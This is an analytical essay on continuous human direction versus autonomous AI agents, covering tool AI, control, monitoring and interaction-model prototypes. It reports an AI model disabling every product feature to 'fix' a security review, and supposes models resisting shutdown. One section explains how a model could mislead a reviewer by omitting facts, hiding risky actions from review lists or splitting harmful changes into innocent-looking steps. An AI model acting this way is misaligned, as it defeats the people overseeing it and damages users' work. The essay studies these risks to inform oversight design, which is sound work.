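The best-known image for this position is the tandem bicycle, which Mira Murati, who runs Thinking Machines, used at a Bloomberg event in June 2026. CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on human-AI collaboration* (2026) quotes her as saying that "human in the loop" is inadequate because it sounds like a checkpoint where somebody signs off. She prefers the tandem, on which both riders pedal and the stronger one pedals harder uphill. The image conveys shared effort well but leaves control unclear, because she says both riders have their hands on the wheel, while on an ordinary tandem only the front rider steers.

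In the longer interview, CEOInterviews' *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), Murati calls autonomy "a very important part" of advanced AI, but says that researchers have neglected the messier work of finding out what people intend. She complains that current models are almost deaf and blind while they think, a problem her company's interaction models are meant to fix. She also calls AI a tool for thought and compares it to Arabic numerals, which let a child do sums that would be very hard in Roman numerals. This comparison is closer to the personal-computer argument than anything in the essay. Like Kay, she thinks that the way a tool presents a problem changes who can solve it.

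### Automation as one direction among several

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, come to a similar conclusion through economics and the sociology of their own fields. They reject the assumption that AI inherently leads to the automation of all human labour. They argue that AI, like any technology, can develop in several directions, and that researchers have put too much effort into automation, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science. They accept that automation is sometimes good and that some people oppose it out of narrow self-interest.

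Unger and Narayanan want agents to reveal their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that people can work on those steps directly. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which developers had trained coding agents to produce only finished programs in machine code. Engineers could run these programs but not read or edit them, and Unger and Narayanan think the agents would replace engineers instead of extending their abilities. They argue that other professions are in that position now. Software has huge public archives that record each step of the work, while law and medicine have no equivalent, so models in those fields learn what finished documents look like but not how people produce them.

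The thought experiment is a good argument for readable steps, but Karpathy's experience limits what it proves. He works in the one field that already has them, and he has still handed nearly all the typing to agents. Source code lets him inspect and change the work, but having that option doesn't make him want to use it.

Unger and Narayanan also worry about slow responses. They write that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, you would at best be delegating rather than having a conversation. Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Collaborative Partner*, likewise complain that people and AI systems communicate in rigid turns and complete sentences. The wish for collaboration is older than language-model agents. *Agency + Automation*, a 2019 conference talk, warned that focusing on purely automated methods means giving up promising designs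 in which computers enrich people's intellectual work.

Several of these critics blame the way models are measured. Thinking Machines objects that the field judges models by the length of the software tasks they can finish alone, a measure that leaves out what people and machines could do together. Feng and colleagues argue that such benchmarks probably help keep research focused on automation. This criticism of the benchmarks is fair, but it doesn't show that the joint work would turn out better if someone measured it.

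### Who profits from each answer

Most of the organisations in this dispute sell one of the two designs. Thinking Machines was valued at $12 billion in January 2026, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). In its essay, the company says openly that a business that makes AI for customization and collaboration benefits when its customers build on what makes them different. The essay also served to introduce a product, since five days later the company released Inkling, a model whose weights anyone can download, as *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (Wheatley, 2026) reports.

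OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, since they sell agents and an agent that works for hours uses a lot of paid computation. Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He had changed his mind about coding agents months earlier, so the job doesn't explain the change. His enthusiastic June post about Claude Fable 5, which Willison also quotes, came after he joined the company that makes it.

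Talk of collaboration doesn't reliably show which side someone is on. In Amazon's *The modern productivity paradox*, a laboratory that builds agents promises that they will work with people and not outthink them. Unger and Narayanan don't sell AI systems, which is a reason to give their version of the argument some extra weight, though academics have favourite research programmes too.

### The analogy as an argument

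Of these writers, Karpathy leans most on the history of computing. Made into a full argument for human direction, his comparison needs five premises:

1. Early computers were powerful, but few people could direct them, because the only ways in were typed commands and jobs handed over whole.
2. The graphical interface put many more people in control by showing them the work and letting them change it in small, reversible steps.
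3. Language models are now where computers were then, powerful machines behind a text box.
4. A model is enough like a personal computer that an interface of the same kind would give people control over it too.
5. That control is worth more than the time people would save by delegating.

Conclusion: developers should build AI mainly for continuous direction, and only secondarily as agents.

Karpathy asserts something close to the first three premises and hopes for the fourth. The last premise and the conclusion are stronger than anything he said, because an autonomy slider leaves that choice to the user.

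The history of personal computing supports the first premise and mostly supports the second, although cheap chips also contributed. A critic can object that the graphical interface gave people control by hiding the machine from them. A user who drags a document to the wastebasket doesn't see the file table or the disk, and the document may stay on the disk after it disappears from the screen. Defenders can reply that the interface hid only details users didn't care about, such as which sector of the disk held a letter.

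That reply works less well for a model, because some of what it does out of sight matters to her, such as deciding that two Smiths are one customer. A designer of AI interfaces has to choose which of these decisions to show, while the designers of the desktop could hide nearly everything below the level of the document. The display also has to be trustworthy. Cursor's red and green lines are trustworthy because ordinary software compares the old file with the new one and lists every difference. A summary the model writes of its own work may leave something out.

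**Is AI stuck behind a text box?** The third premise is clearly wrong in one respect, because the text box has opened AI to ordinary people, whereas the terminals of the 1960s kept them out of computing. Karpathy himself points out that early computers served armies and governments first, while language models reached the public almost at once, and he says he uses them largely for questions like how to boil an egg. People can instruct a language model in a language they already speak, so they need not memorise commands even without a graphical interface.

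Defenders can answer that being able to ask an agent for something is different from being able to steer it. The office manager can easily tell an agent to tidy her table, but she would struggle to inspect 300 merges by reading a paragraph of text. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it narrows the analogy, because access is no longer the difficulty and an interface for AI would mainly improve checking and correction. Nobody knows yet how far that improvement extends beyond programming. Karpathy asked what the red and green lines would look like in Photoshop and left the question open.

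The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is also where models and personal computers differ most. Unlike a word processor, which simply carried out commands, a model has to interpret its user's instructions. In October 2026 Willison relayed an account from a team that had asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to apply the fixes from a security review. The model secured the insecure features by disabling every feature in the product. Defenders of the argument can fairly say that this is a reason for more direction, since someone watching the changes arrive would have stopped the model at the first disabled feature. But then the case for watching rests on the model's unreliability, a problem that personal computers hardly posed.

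A personal computer also had no goals and took no initiative. Karpathy's agent Dobby messages him unprompted when the cameras show that a delivery truck has dropped off a parcel. The best defense of the analogy is that this initiative comes largely from the harness, the software around the model, which developers can set to pause. But that doesn't settle whether training could also give a model aims that its developer didn't choose, and pausing helps less if the model has reasons to make its proposals look good.

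People owned their personal computers, and no company could change the spreadsheet program overnight or take it away. Most AI users today don't own the computing power they rely on, and Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* calls them "thin clients." Karpathy compares a failure at a big provider to a brownout in the electricity supply. Thinking Machines offers models that customers can own and retrain, and argues that a prompt changes only a model's surface behavior, while its deeper behavior stays in the weights. *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a summary of Karpathy's talk, suggests that personal computing may return as smaller models become able to run on people's own machines.

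Ownership and human direction don't have to go together, though. In February 2026 Karpathy bought a Mac Mini to experiment with "Claws", agents that generally run on their owner's hardware and can schedule tasks for themselves. An Apple Store employee told him the machines were selling very fast. He had previously named the Mac Mini as an early sign of personal computing, and it had become popular for running agents.

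Speed is the hardest difference to answer. At two seconds a line, Karpathy would need five and a half hours to read a 10,000-line change. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up one of the company's programs. Within about two days the agent ran some 120 experiments and produced 93 sets of changes. Lütke could rely on 974 automatic tests to catch breakages. This is a form of control, but he had to exercise it through the tests rather than by watching the agent.

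Defenders can ask for smaller steps, which gives up much of the speed, or for a better overview. Adomaitis, of the Swedish research institute RISE, proposes a better overview, modeled on strategy games. A player sees the whole map, zooms in where something needs attention, and can stop or redirect units, but doesn't control every unit all the time. The design is promising, but its units are agents, so at high speed the graphical interface remains mainly as a way to supervise delegated work. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* points out that a single scale of autonomy no longer describes people who run many agents at once. A person using such a map might steer one agent closely while fifty others work unobserved.

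The personal computer is not evidence for or against the fifth premise, because it never competed with delegation. Karpathy's choice counts against the premise, at least for programming. He knew about the agents' mistakes and still called the change a "net huge improvement". He said the main benefit was that he could take on projects that would not have been worth the effort before. Without an agent, he often would not have done those projects at all, so time saved is the wrong measure of the benefit.

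### Better work, human power and safety

Advocates often speak as if human direction produced better work, kept people skilled and powerful, and made AI safer all at once. These claims need different evidence, and each could be true without the others.

The claim about better work depends mainly on the person knowing something relevant that she hasn't written down, and it fails for chess, as Thinking Machines accepts. Even where she has such knowledge, continuous direction is only one way to obtain it. An agent could learn about the Smiths by asking the manager a single question. The personal-computer analogy adds little here because it compares good interfaces with bad ones rather than interfaces with agents.

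The analogy better supports the claim about power. Graphical interfaces let millions of people use machines that had belonged to specialists, and a better interface to AI might likewise let people without training direct it in detail. But personal computers also spread power by being cheap and privately owned, which is not true of the AI most people use.

Karpathy says he is slowly losing his ability to write code by hand, and that being good at reviewing code doesn't preserve it. He also often repeats a line he read online, "You can outsource your thinking but you can't outsource your understanding." If he is right about reviewing, an interface in which people mostly accept and reject proposals may not keep them skilled either. To stay skilled, they would have to keep doing some of the work themselves, as Toyota's craftsmen did.

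Thinking Machines also makes a political version of the argument. Governments and companies depend on what people produce, which gives them a reason to care what people want. If AI did most valuable work alone, that reason would weaken. This mechanism is credible, but it depends on people contributing something of value. If the law requires a clerk to approve each of an agent's decisions, but the clerk never improves any of them, the clerk has a job but little bargaining power. The political argument therefore relies partly on the earlier claim about better work.

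An AI could keep people safe while leaving them no power. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a vision common among AI researchers in San Francisco, in which humanity hands control of its future to an AI it has judged benevolent. A worker at one of the big laboratories told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. If the AI really were benevolent, people would be safe and comfortable but would decide nothing important. Teslo would object to this loss of self-determination even if safety were guaranteed.

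The reverse case is a person with full control who wants to do harm. Thinking Machines concedes that anyone who can deeply shape a model can also make it harmful. It still wants many owners to align many different models, because a single place that sets the values of AI would be valuable to anyone who took control of it. This approach would make power less concentrated but could make misuse more likely, since each owner who can retrain a model may also be able to remove its safeguards. The company promises research on making models safer while letting owners keep them.

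The analogy supports a limited claim about safety from the system's own errors. Visible, reversible steps helped people notice and repair mistakes on the personal computer, and they should also help when an AI system makes ordinary mistakes slowly enough for a person to follow. The personal computer never tried to deceive its user, so its history isn't evidence of whether the same display would protect a user from an AI system that did.

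## Theoretical arguments about tools, agents and control

Long before language models could edit a table, theorists of AI risk were asking whether an AI system would have any reason to deceive its user. Karnofsky (2012) gave an early answer in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI.

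### Tool AI and its critics

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky generalised the example into two short programs, one for a tool and one for an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives.

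The tool's second step is supposed to make it safe. The program is written only to display a result, not to achieve anything further by displaying it, so a misleading display would serve no purpose. It may misinterpret a question and rank a bad route first, but Karnofsky saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery". He also thought programmers could nearly always replace the instruction to execute with one to communicate.

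He answered three objections in advance. He argued that a tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it, and that a tool that improves its own code can stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. He also argued that someone who releases an agent to outrun competitors is already ignoring ordinary caution, so they would probably ignore the institute's safety theory too. The third answer is an effective criticism of the institute, but it also implies that tool AI doesn't protect anyone from people who prefer agents.

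*Tools versus agents* illustrates the purpose of the design with a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and returns two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. With a tool, a person can read both plans and reject the first, but this works only if the summary of that plan mentions the killing.

The institute's researchers focused on this weakness in their reply. A map can show a whole route, but no one could read all the consequences of a plan for an economy, so the program needs a criterion for choosing what to report. If it picks the report that leads to the best outcome by its own measure, it may report something false because the falsehood gets the reader to do what scores well. Rewarding accurate beliefs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a true report also has effects. For example, a patient might ask for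 the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and telling him that he is certain to die soon could hasten his death, which would end the disease at no cost.

They also doubted that people could check the answers. When a chess computer recommends a move, the full reason for it is a tree of billions of positions. A driver can judge a route because she knows the town, but she doesn't know enough to judge a strand of DNA that is supposed to cure cancer. This objection is stronger for some problems than for others. A laboratory can test a drug without understanding how the program found it, and some mathematical answers are hard to find but easy to verify. A strategy for a company or a country is hard to test before someone acts on it.

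The criticism about reporting applies only to programs that choose their words for their effect on the reader. Google Maps isn't such a program, because it fills in the same few fields every time. Today's language models are closer to being one, since developers train them partly on people's ratings, which rewards answers that people like.

Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the calculating step from the acting step, as they do when they set a harness to pause before every command. But he also expected advanced AI to run mostly as tools because nearly all software did, and that reasoning was wrong. Even in 2012, a lot of software acted without a person's approval, including the stability control in cars.

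### Why tools might become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives an economic argument and a technical one for why this expectation was likely to fail.

The economic argument is that the person becomes the bottleneck. If a human takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, making the machine infinitely fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision can never trade more than twice as fast, however good its software gets. Rivals without an overseer have no such limit, but they also have nobody who can intervene in time. Gwern thinks this helps explain the disaster at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software caused ruinous losses in 2012. The person may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help,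 human players at first added a great deal by choosing among the computer's moves. From about 2007, in Gwern's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games.

The technical argument is that choosing actions helps a system learn as well as act. A program that picks its next experiment usually needs fewer experiments than one that follows a fixed list. A network that chooses which parts of its input to focus on is better at translation and image recognition. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back.

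Gwern uses "action" very broadly in the technical argument. The term covers even deciding which part of a sentence to process, which doesn't let a program spend anyone's money. Developers could allow every internal choice on Gwern's list and still require a person to approve each payment. The gains in learning are therefore a stronger reason to let systems make choices while they compute than to let them act on the world without being asked.

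The economic argument is more persuasive, and the market has mostly confirmed it. But it predicts what companies will build, not whether people can oversee it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the shift from tools to agents.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expected competition to lead to "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover almost any task, and AI could improve very fast, without any single system having long-term goals of its own. Individual services might be agents, but only within their tasks.

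In the office manager's case, one service might standardise phone numbers, another suggest duplicates and a third carry out the merges she accepts. She connects them and can inspect what passes between them. But connecting services is itself a tedious task. If she hands it to a fourth program, the four together do the agent's job, even though none of them is dangerous alone. Unlike a single large model, Drexler's design still has boundaries between services where someone can place a check, but the people who assemble the system decide whether to do so.

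### A system that only explains

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing goals from the model. It argues that current training can produce agents with goals nobody intended. A developer may specify a goal loosely, and a capable system may then meet the goal as written without doing what the developer meant. Or the developer may specify the right goal, but the system learns a different one that produces the same behaviour in training and testing. Almost any goal also gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and gain resources, because both help it achieve that goal.

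The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain what people say and do instead of imitating or pleasing them. The training objective has a single best solution and doesn't depend on the system's effects in the real world, so more computing power should bring the system closer to the correct probabilities. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes the vote, the system can answer as if it did not exist or had no influence.

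Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI to help scientists, to support research on safer AI, and as a guardrail on agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit people had set. It could inspect every action at machine speed, which no office manager can do.

Karnofsky changed only what the program does with the answer it calculates, whereas Bengio and colleagues change what the system learns to do. That gives them a reply to the institute's criticism, because a system trained only to get probabilities right is not rewarded for how a reader reacts.

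But a system without goals is easy to turn into an agent. If it can estimate how likely each action is to make a company money, a short program can repeatedly query it for the best action and carry that action out. The safeguards against hidden goals don't prevent an owner from adding an explicit one. To serve as a guardrail, the system also needs a definition of harm, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it seems impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. The argument about computing power concerns what happens as training approaches the best solution. A real network would only approximate that solution, and the network's probabilities could be poor for the unfamiliar actions that most need checking.

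### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line by how much of a program's operation the model controls:

| Type of system | What the model controls | Who is in control, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program prints its output | The person |
| Router | Which of two paths the program takes | The person decides how things are done, the system when |
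| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The person decides what can be done, the system how |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and the next step | The person decides which functions exist, the system the rest |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | The system |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product marketing, then considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that it increases some benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, but also increases risks to safety, security and privacy. Errors compound over many steps, and steps that look safe individually can combine into something harmful. Developers set guardrails for what they can foresee, but a system that writes its own code can create processes those guardrails don't cover. Mitchell and colleagues therefore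 prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

Their main historical example is from 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised a false alarm. The case is a strong argument for a human veto over an irreversible decision. It doesn't favour continuous direction in particular, because people checked the warning system's output against another source rather than steering the system itself.

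"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" takes a position that is hard to apply because it defines full autonomy in two ways. The text defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table requires only creating and running new code. The table's definition covers every coding agent on the market, while the text's excludes those confined to a sandbox. A ban based on the text's narrower definition is easier to defend, but it would permit most of what companies sell as agents.

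The paper's claim that risk rises as users give up control is plausible when the system's access stays the same, but what a system can access may matter more than how much it does on its own. The paper nearly makes this point when it warns that an agent with access to a bank account could empty it.

### Automation and control as two dimensions

Mitchell and colleagues' table divides a fixed amount of control between the person and the system. Shneiderman denies that the amount is fixed and puts automation and control on separate axes. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he returns to his camera example and adds that more advanced cameras increase the user's control. The camera sets focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, sees the result at once, and can delete it and try again.

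The camera can be high on both automation and control because it automates decisions the photographer mostly doesn't want to make. The correct exposure largely follows from where she points the lens. If the camera also decided whom to photograph, it would be more automated and she would have less control. The two axes are therefore independent only while the extra automation covers decisions the user doesn't care about or has time to check. Formatting phone numbers meets that condition, but the three hundred merges meet it only if the manager spends 50 minutes checking them, because only she can judge some of them.

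Speed also limits human control. People can control something as fast as an airbag only beforehand, through testing and settings, or afterwards, through records. Shneiderman wants every robot to have the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would help engineers prevent later accidents but wouldn't help the person in the first one.

Shneiderman's second axis is also difficult to measure. He writes that most apps now give users more control by showing them routes on maps or portfolios in line graphs. Such displays help people understand what is happening, but watching a share price fall gives them no more power over it. With an AI system, a user might feel in charge because the screen is clear, even though the system makes the decisions that matter.

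### When to act without asking

In 1999, Horvitz proposed a rule for deciding when a system should act alone, which he meant as a way to combine agents with direct manipulation. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied the rule to LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment for her to correct.

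Begin with the choice between acting and doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that she wants the action, given what the system has seen. There are four possible outcomes, each with a value *u* to the user:

Expected value of acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

Expected value of doing nothing = *p* × *u*(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(nothing, unwanted)

Now call the gain from acting rightly *G*, which is *u*(act, wanted) minus *u*(nothing, wanted). Call the loss from acting wrongly *L*, which is *u*(nothing, unwanted) minus *u*(act, unwanted). (In Horvitz's own notation, G is the user's goal.) Subtracting the second line from the first shows that acting is better when

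*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good, so that *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, the system should act only when *p* exceeds 0.8. With *L* = 99, the threshold is 0.99. Making actions easier to undo reduces *L*. If the manager can reverse a bad merge with one click and *L* falls to 0.25, the threshold drops to 0.2.

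The result changes if the system can ask the user before acting. Suppose the time and annoyance of a question amount to a loss of 0.1 for the user, who always answers correctly. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, the system should stay silent while *p* is below 0.1, ask between 0.1 and 0.975, and act without asking above 0.975. In this example, the simple threshold of 0.8 applies when the loss from asking is 0.8 or more, because asking is then not worthwhile. LookOut let users set the two thresholds, which made it an early autonomy slider.

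How well the rule works depends on how accurately the system estimates *p*. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a certain kind of pair is one customer, but only 60% of such pairs are. With *L* = 4, it expects to gain 0.5 per merge but loses 1.0 on average. When the stakes are higher, smaller errors do more damage. With *L* = 99, an agent that estimates 0.995 when the truth is 0.95 also expects to gain 0.5 per merge, but loses 4.0 on average. Being too cautious does less damage. If the agent estimates 0.7 when the truth is 0.9, and *L* is 4, it doesn't merge the pair and the user misses an average gain of 0.5.

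Overconfidence is also hard for the agent to discover, because it asks no questions in the cases where it is overconfident. Horvitz partly avoided the problem by keeping *L* small. The user could edit LookOut's guess before saving it, and if the program couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. An agent that sends invoices has no similarly harmless fallback. The rule also assumes that the system uses the user's values for *G* and *L*, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee this.

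### Checking 400 actions

In Horvitz's calculation, each question is a small, fixed burden on the user, and the answer is reliable. Neither assumption holds when an agent asks hundreds of questions in a row. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 400 actions, two of which will do damage unless the reviewer stops them.

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions, two of them harmful, and its user must approve each one. At five seconds per action, this takes her about 33 minutes. If she notices 90% of harmful actions, she misses 0.2 on average. But people are bad at watching for rare faults, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983, and if approval fatigue cuts her detection rate to 30%, she misses 1.4. Alternatively, the system could show her only the 20 riskiest actions. If these include 80% of the harmful ones on average, and she catches 90% of those because she has so few actions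 to review, she misses 0.56.

| What the person reviews | Share of harm shown to her | Share of that she catches | Time at 5 seconds each | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, attentively | 100% | 90% | 33 minutes | 0.2 |
| All 400, tired | 100% | 30% | 33 minutes | 1.4 |
| 20 risky actions | 80% | 90% | under 2 minutes | 0.56 |
| 20 badly chosen actions | 30% | 90% | under 2 minutes | 1.46 |

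A full review catches more harm than the short list only if the reviewer's detection rate stays above 72% (80% of 90%). The better method therefore depends on how much her attention declines over 400 approvals and on how well the system picks the 20 actions. If the list contains only 30% of the harm, reviewing it catches slightly less than a tired reviewer would catch by looking at everything.

The example also assumes that five seconds is enough to recognise a harmful action. A reviewer with 33 minutes and a list of only 20 actions could spend 100 seconds on each, which might be enough to look up the two Smiths. The example counts every harm equally, too, although one irreversible payment may matter more than several bad merges. If the payment is among the 20% of harm that the list leaves out, the average does not show that the reviewer missed the worst harm.

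Both kinds of review are oversight by approval, which differs somewhat from working through a human-directed interface. Someone who works on the table herself may stay more alert than someone who only approves changes, or she may click through proposals just as carelessly. The arithmetic can't be used to determine which is true, because the detection rate is one of its inputs.

### Limits, monitoring and a stop

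Those who build agents can reply that oversight should come from narrow permissions, monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agent, rather than from approving each action. An employer similarly limits what an employee can spend, checks the accounts and can dismiss him, without approving everything he does. Limits have the advantage of not depending on anyone's attention. If the firm's agent has no permission to send invoices, one of the two harmful actions may become impossible, which would halve the expected number of misses in every row of the table.

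Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) applies part of this approach to the model itself. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft AI opened the draft to public consultation in September with *Humanist AI in practice* (2026).

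*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent may find a process that overrides a guardrail, and the second requirement addresses this danger. Under the code, an agent that can't remove duplicates without access to the billing system should report that it failed.

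A code of this kind can permit a lot of delegation, because a person can keep the final say without watching each step. But it describes how a model should behave, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A model that has learned to accept shutdown may still resist in a situation its training didn't cover. A stop is guaranteed only if it works without the model's cooperation, for example because the harness or the operating system cuts off the agent's access.

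Stopping an agent, even immediately and reliably, does not undo the actions it has already taken. An agent that takes one action every three seconds completes 400 in 20 minutes, so a manager who checks after ten minutes finds 200 already done. Monitoring software can react sooner, but either someone must specify in advance what it should detect, or it must assess harm itself, as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would. Agents therefore need limits most where their actions are hard to undo, because stopping them and logging their actions help least in those cases.

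### When the model misleads its user

Most of these arguments assume that the person sees a fair account of what the system is doing. Karnofsky made the assumption explicit when he argued that a tool would have no reason to mislead. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems behaved deceptively, so developers can't rely on this assumption with current models.

A close interface doesn't by itself protect against a model that misleads its user. The manager sees two rows and a proposal to merge them. If the model writes the reason for the merge, it can omit that the birth dates differ. If it chooses which proposals to show, it can leave one out. It can also split a harmful change into steps that each look reasonable, and she may approve every one. Being able to reverse each step doesn't help her until she realises something is wrong. Close direction might even make the problem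 worse if the developer trains the model on her clicks, because that rewards the model for proposals she accepts, whether or not they are right.

Deception also changes the results for the 400 actions. A short list works only if something other than the deceptive model chooses it. If the model rates the risk of its own actions and leaves both harmful ones off the list, a reviewer who checks only the list misses both, while the tired reviewer who checks all 400 still catches an average of 0.6 of the two. She would catch fewer if the model also disguised them.

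Some protections don't rely on the model's honesty, such as a change log kept by ordinary software, a separate monitor, or a block on access to the billing system. The manager can use these with either an agent or a human-directed interface. The interface also lets her apply her own knowledge of the customers, which helps against deception when she knows something the model can't hide, such as the fact that the Smiths are father and son.

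## Prototypes built for continuous human direction

In May 2026, two months before publishing its essay, Thinking Machines Lab previewed a system built on the same ideas. *Interaction Models* describes an AI model that listens, watches and talks at the same time. Other researchers have kept the ordinary agent and built a shared workspace around it, where the user and the agent write a plan together and divide up the steps. These systems all run, so continuous direction is feasible. Their developers mostly tested how fast the systems respond, how many tasks they finish and whether people like them, so it is still unclear how many mistakes a user would catch.

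### How the interaction model works

Most models take turns with their users, starting work only when the user's message is complete. A model receives nothing new while it generates a reply, so it can't respond if the user corrects herself or opens a different file. Voice assistants hide this with a voice-activity detector, a separate component that detects speech and silence to signal when a turn has ended. Thinking Machines Lab objects that this component is much less intelligent than the model it serves. It also reacts only to sound, so such an assistant may agree to count someone's push-ups and then stay silent because no sound triggers its next turn.

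The interaction model replaces long turns with very short ones:

1. The model takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text.
2. It generates 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech, text or silence.
3. The server adds the next 200 milliseconds of input to the same running sequence, and the cycle repeats.

Goedecke, a blogger, points out that the model, like any language model, is either reading or writing at a given moment, but it switches so often that the user hardly notices. During a ten-second answer it takes in 50 slices of input. If the manager says "no, the other column" in the third second, her words reach the model while it is still talking. Goedecke also notes that the idea isn't new. The company itself cites earlier systems such as Moshi, which it describes as smaller and built more for speed than intelligence.

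A fifth of a second is too short for planning or research. When a request needs either, the interaction model sends the whole conversation to a second model, which works in the background and can use tools. The background model streams its results back, and the interaction model works them into the conversation at a suitable moment. The user can keep talking in the meantime.

### What the company measured

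The previewed model, TML-Interaction-Small, has 276 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 12 billion of them at a time. The company compared it with six configurations of rival voice models, four that respond immediately and two that do extra reasoning before responding.

| Test | Interaction model | Best rival that answers at once | Best rival that thinks first |
|---|---|---|---|
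| Delay before replying (FD-bench v1) | 0.40 s | 0.57 s | 0.94 s |
| Handling interruptions and other speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 54.3 | 47.8 |
| Tool tasks completed at the first attempt (FD-bench v3) | 68.0%, with background model | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| Following instructions in spoken conversation (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Reasoning from speech (BigBench Audio) | 75.7%, or 96.5% with background model | 81.4% | 96.6% |
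| Questions about live video (QIVD) | 54.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% |
| Following written instructions (IFEval) | 89.7% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests (Harmbench) | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The model clearly leads on timing. It does worst on questions about live video, where five of the six rival models beat it, and models that reason before responding do better on several of the intelligence tests. The comparison dates from May 2026, and the field has advanced since.

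FD-bench v1.5 is the most relevant of these tests to oversight. It plays recordings of a user interrupting, murmuring agreement or talking to someone else, or of other people talking in the background, and checks whether the model responds at the right times. A high score suggests that the model will stop talking when its user interrupts, but it doesn't show that saying "stop" would halt a task the background model had already begun.

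The company also tested whether models can speak up unprompted, for example by counting repetitions in an exercise video or announcing when someone starts and finishes an action. It reports that rival models stayed silent or answered wrongly. The company created or adapted these tests to capture abilities that existing benchmarks missed, so its own model was likely to do well. Still, an AI system that speaks up on its own could be useful to a supervisor, because it could mention the two Smiths as soon as it came across them.

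In the preview, continuous sound and video quickly fill the model's context, so very long sessions remain difficult. A poor internet connection makes the experience much worse, and the company's larger models were too slow to run this way.

### The agent in the background

This design also delegates work. If the manager asks the interaction model to clean her table, the background model does the merging, and she learns about it through the interaction model. The two models share their context, so she can ask about progress at any point, which is better than waiting for a report after lunch. But the announcement describes no log, plan or approval step for the background work. She depends on one model's account of what another has done, and that account may leave out the Smiths. The interaction model can also generate visual displays while it talks, so designers could build a product that shows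 her each merge.

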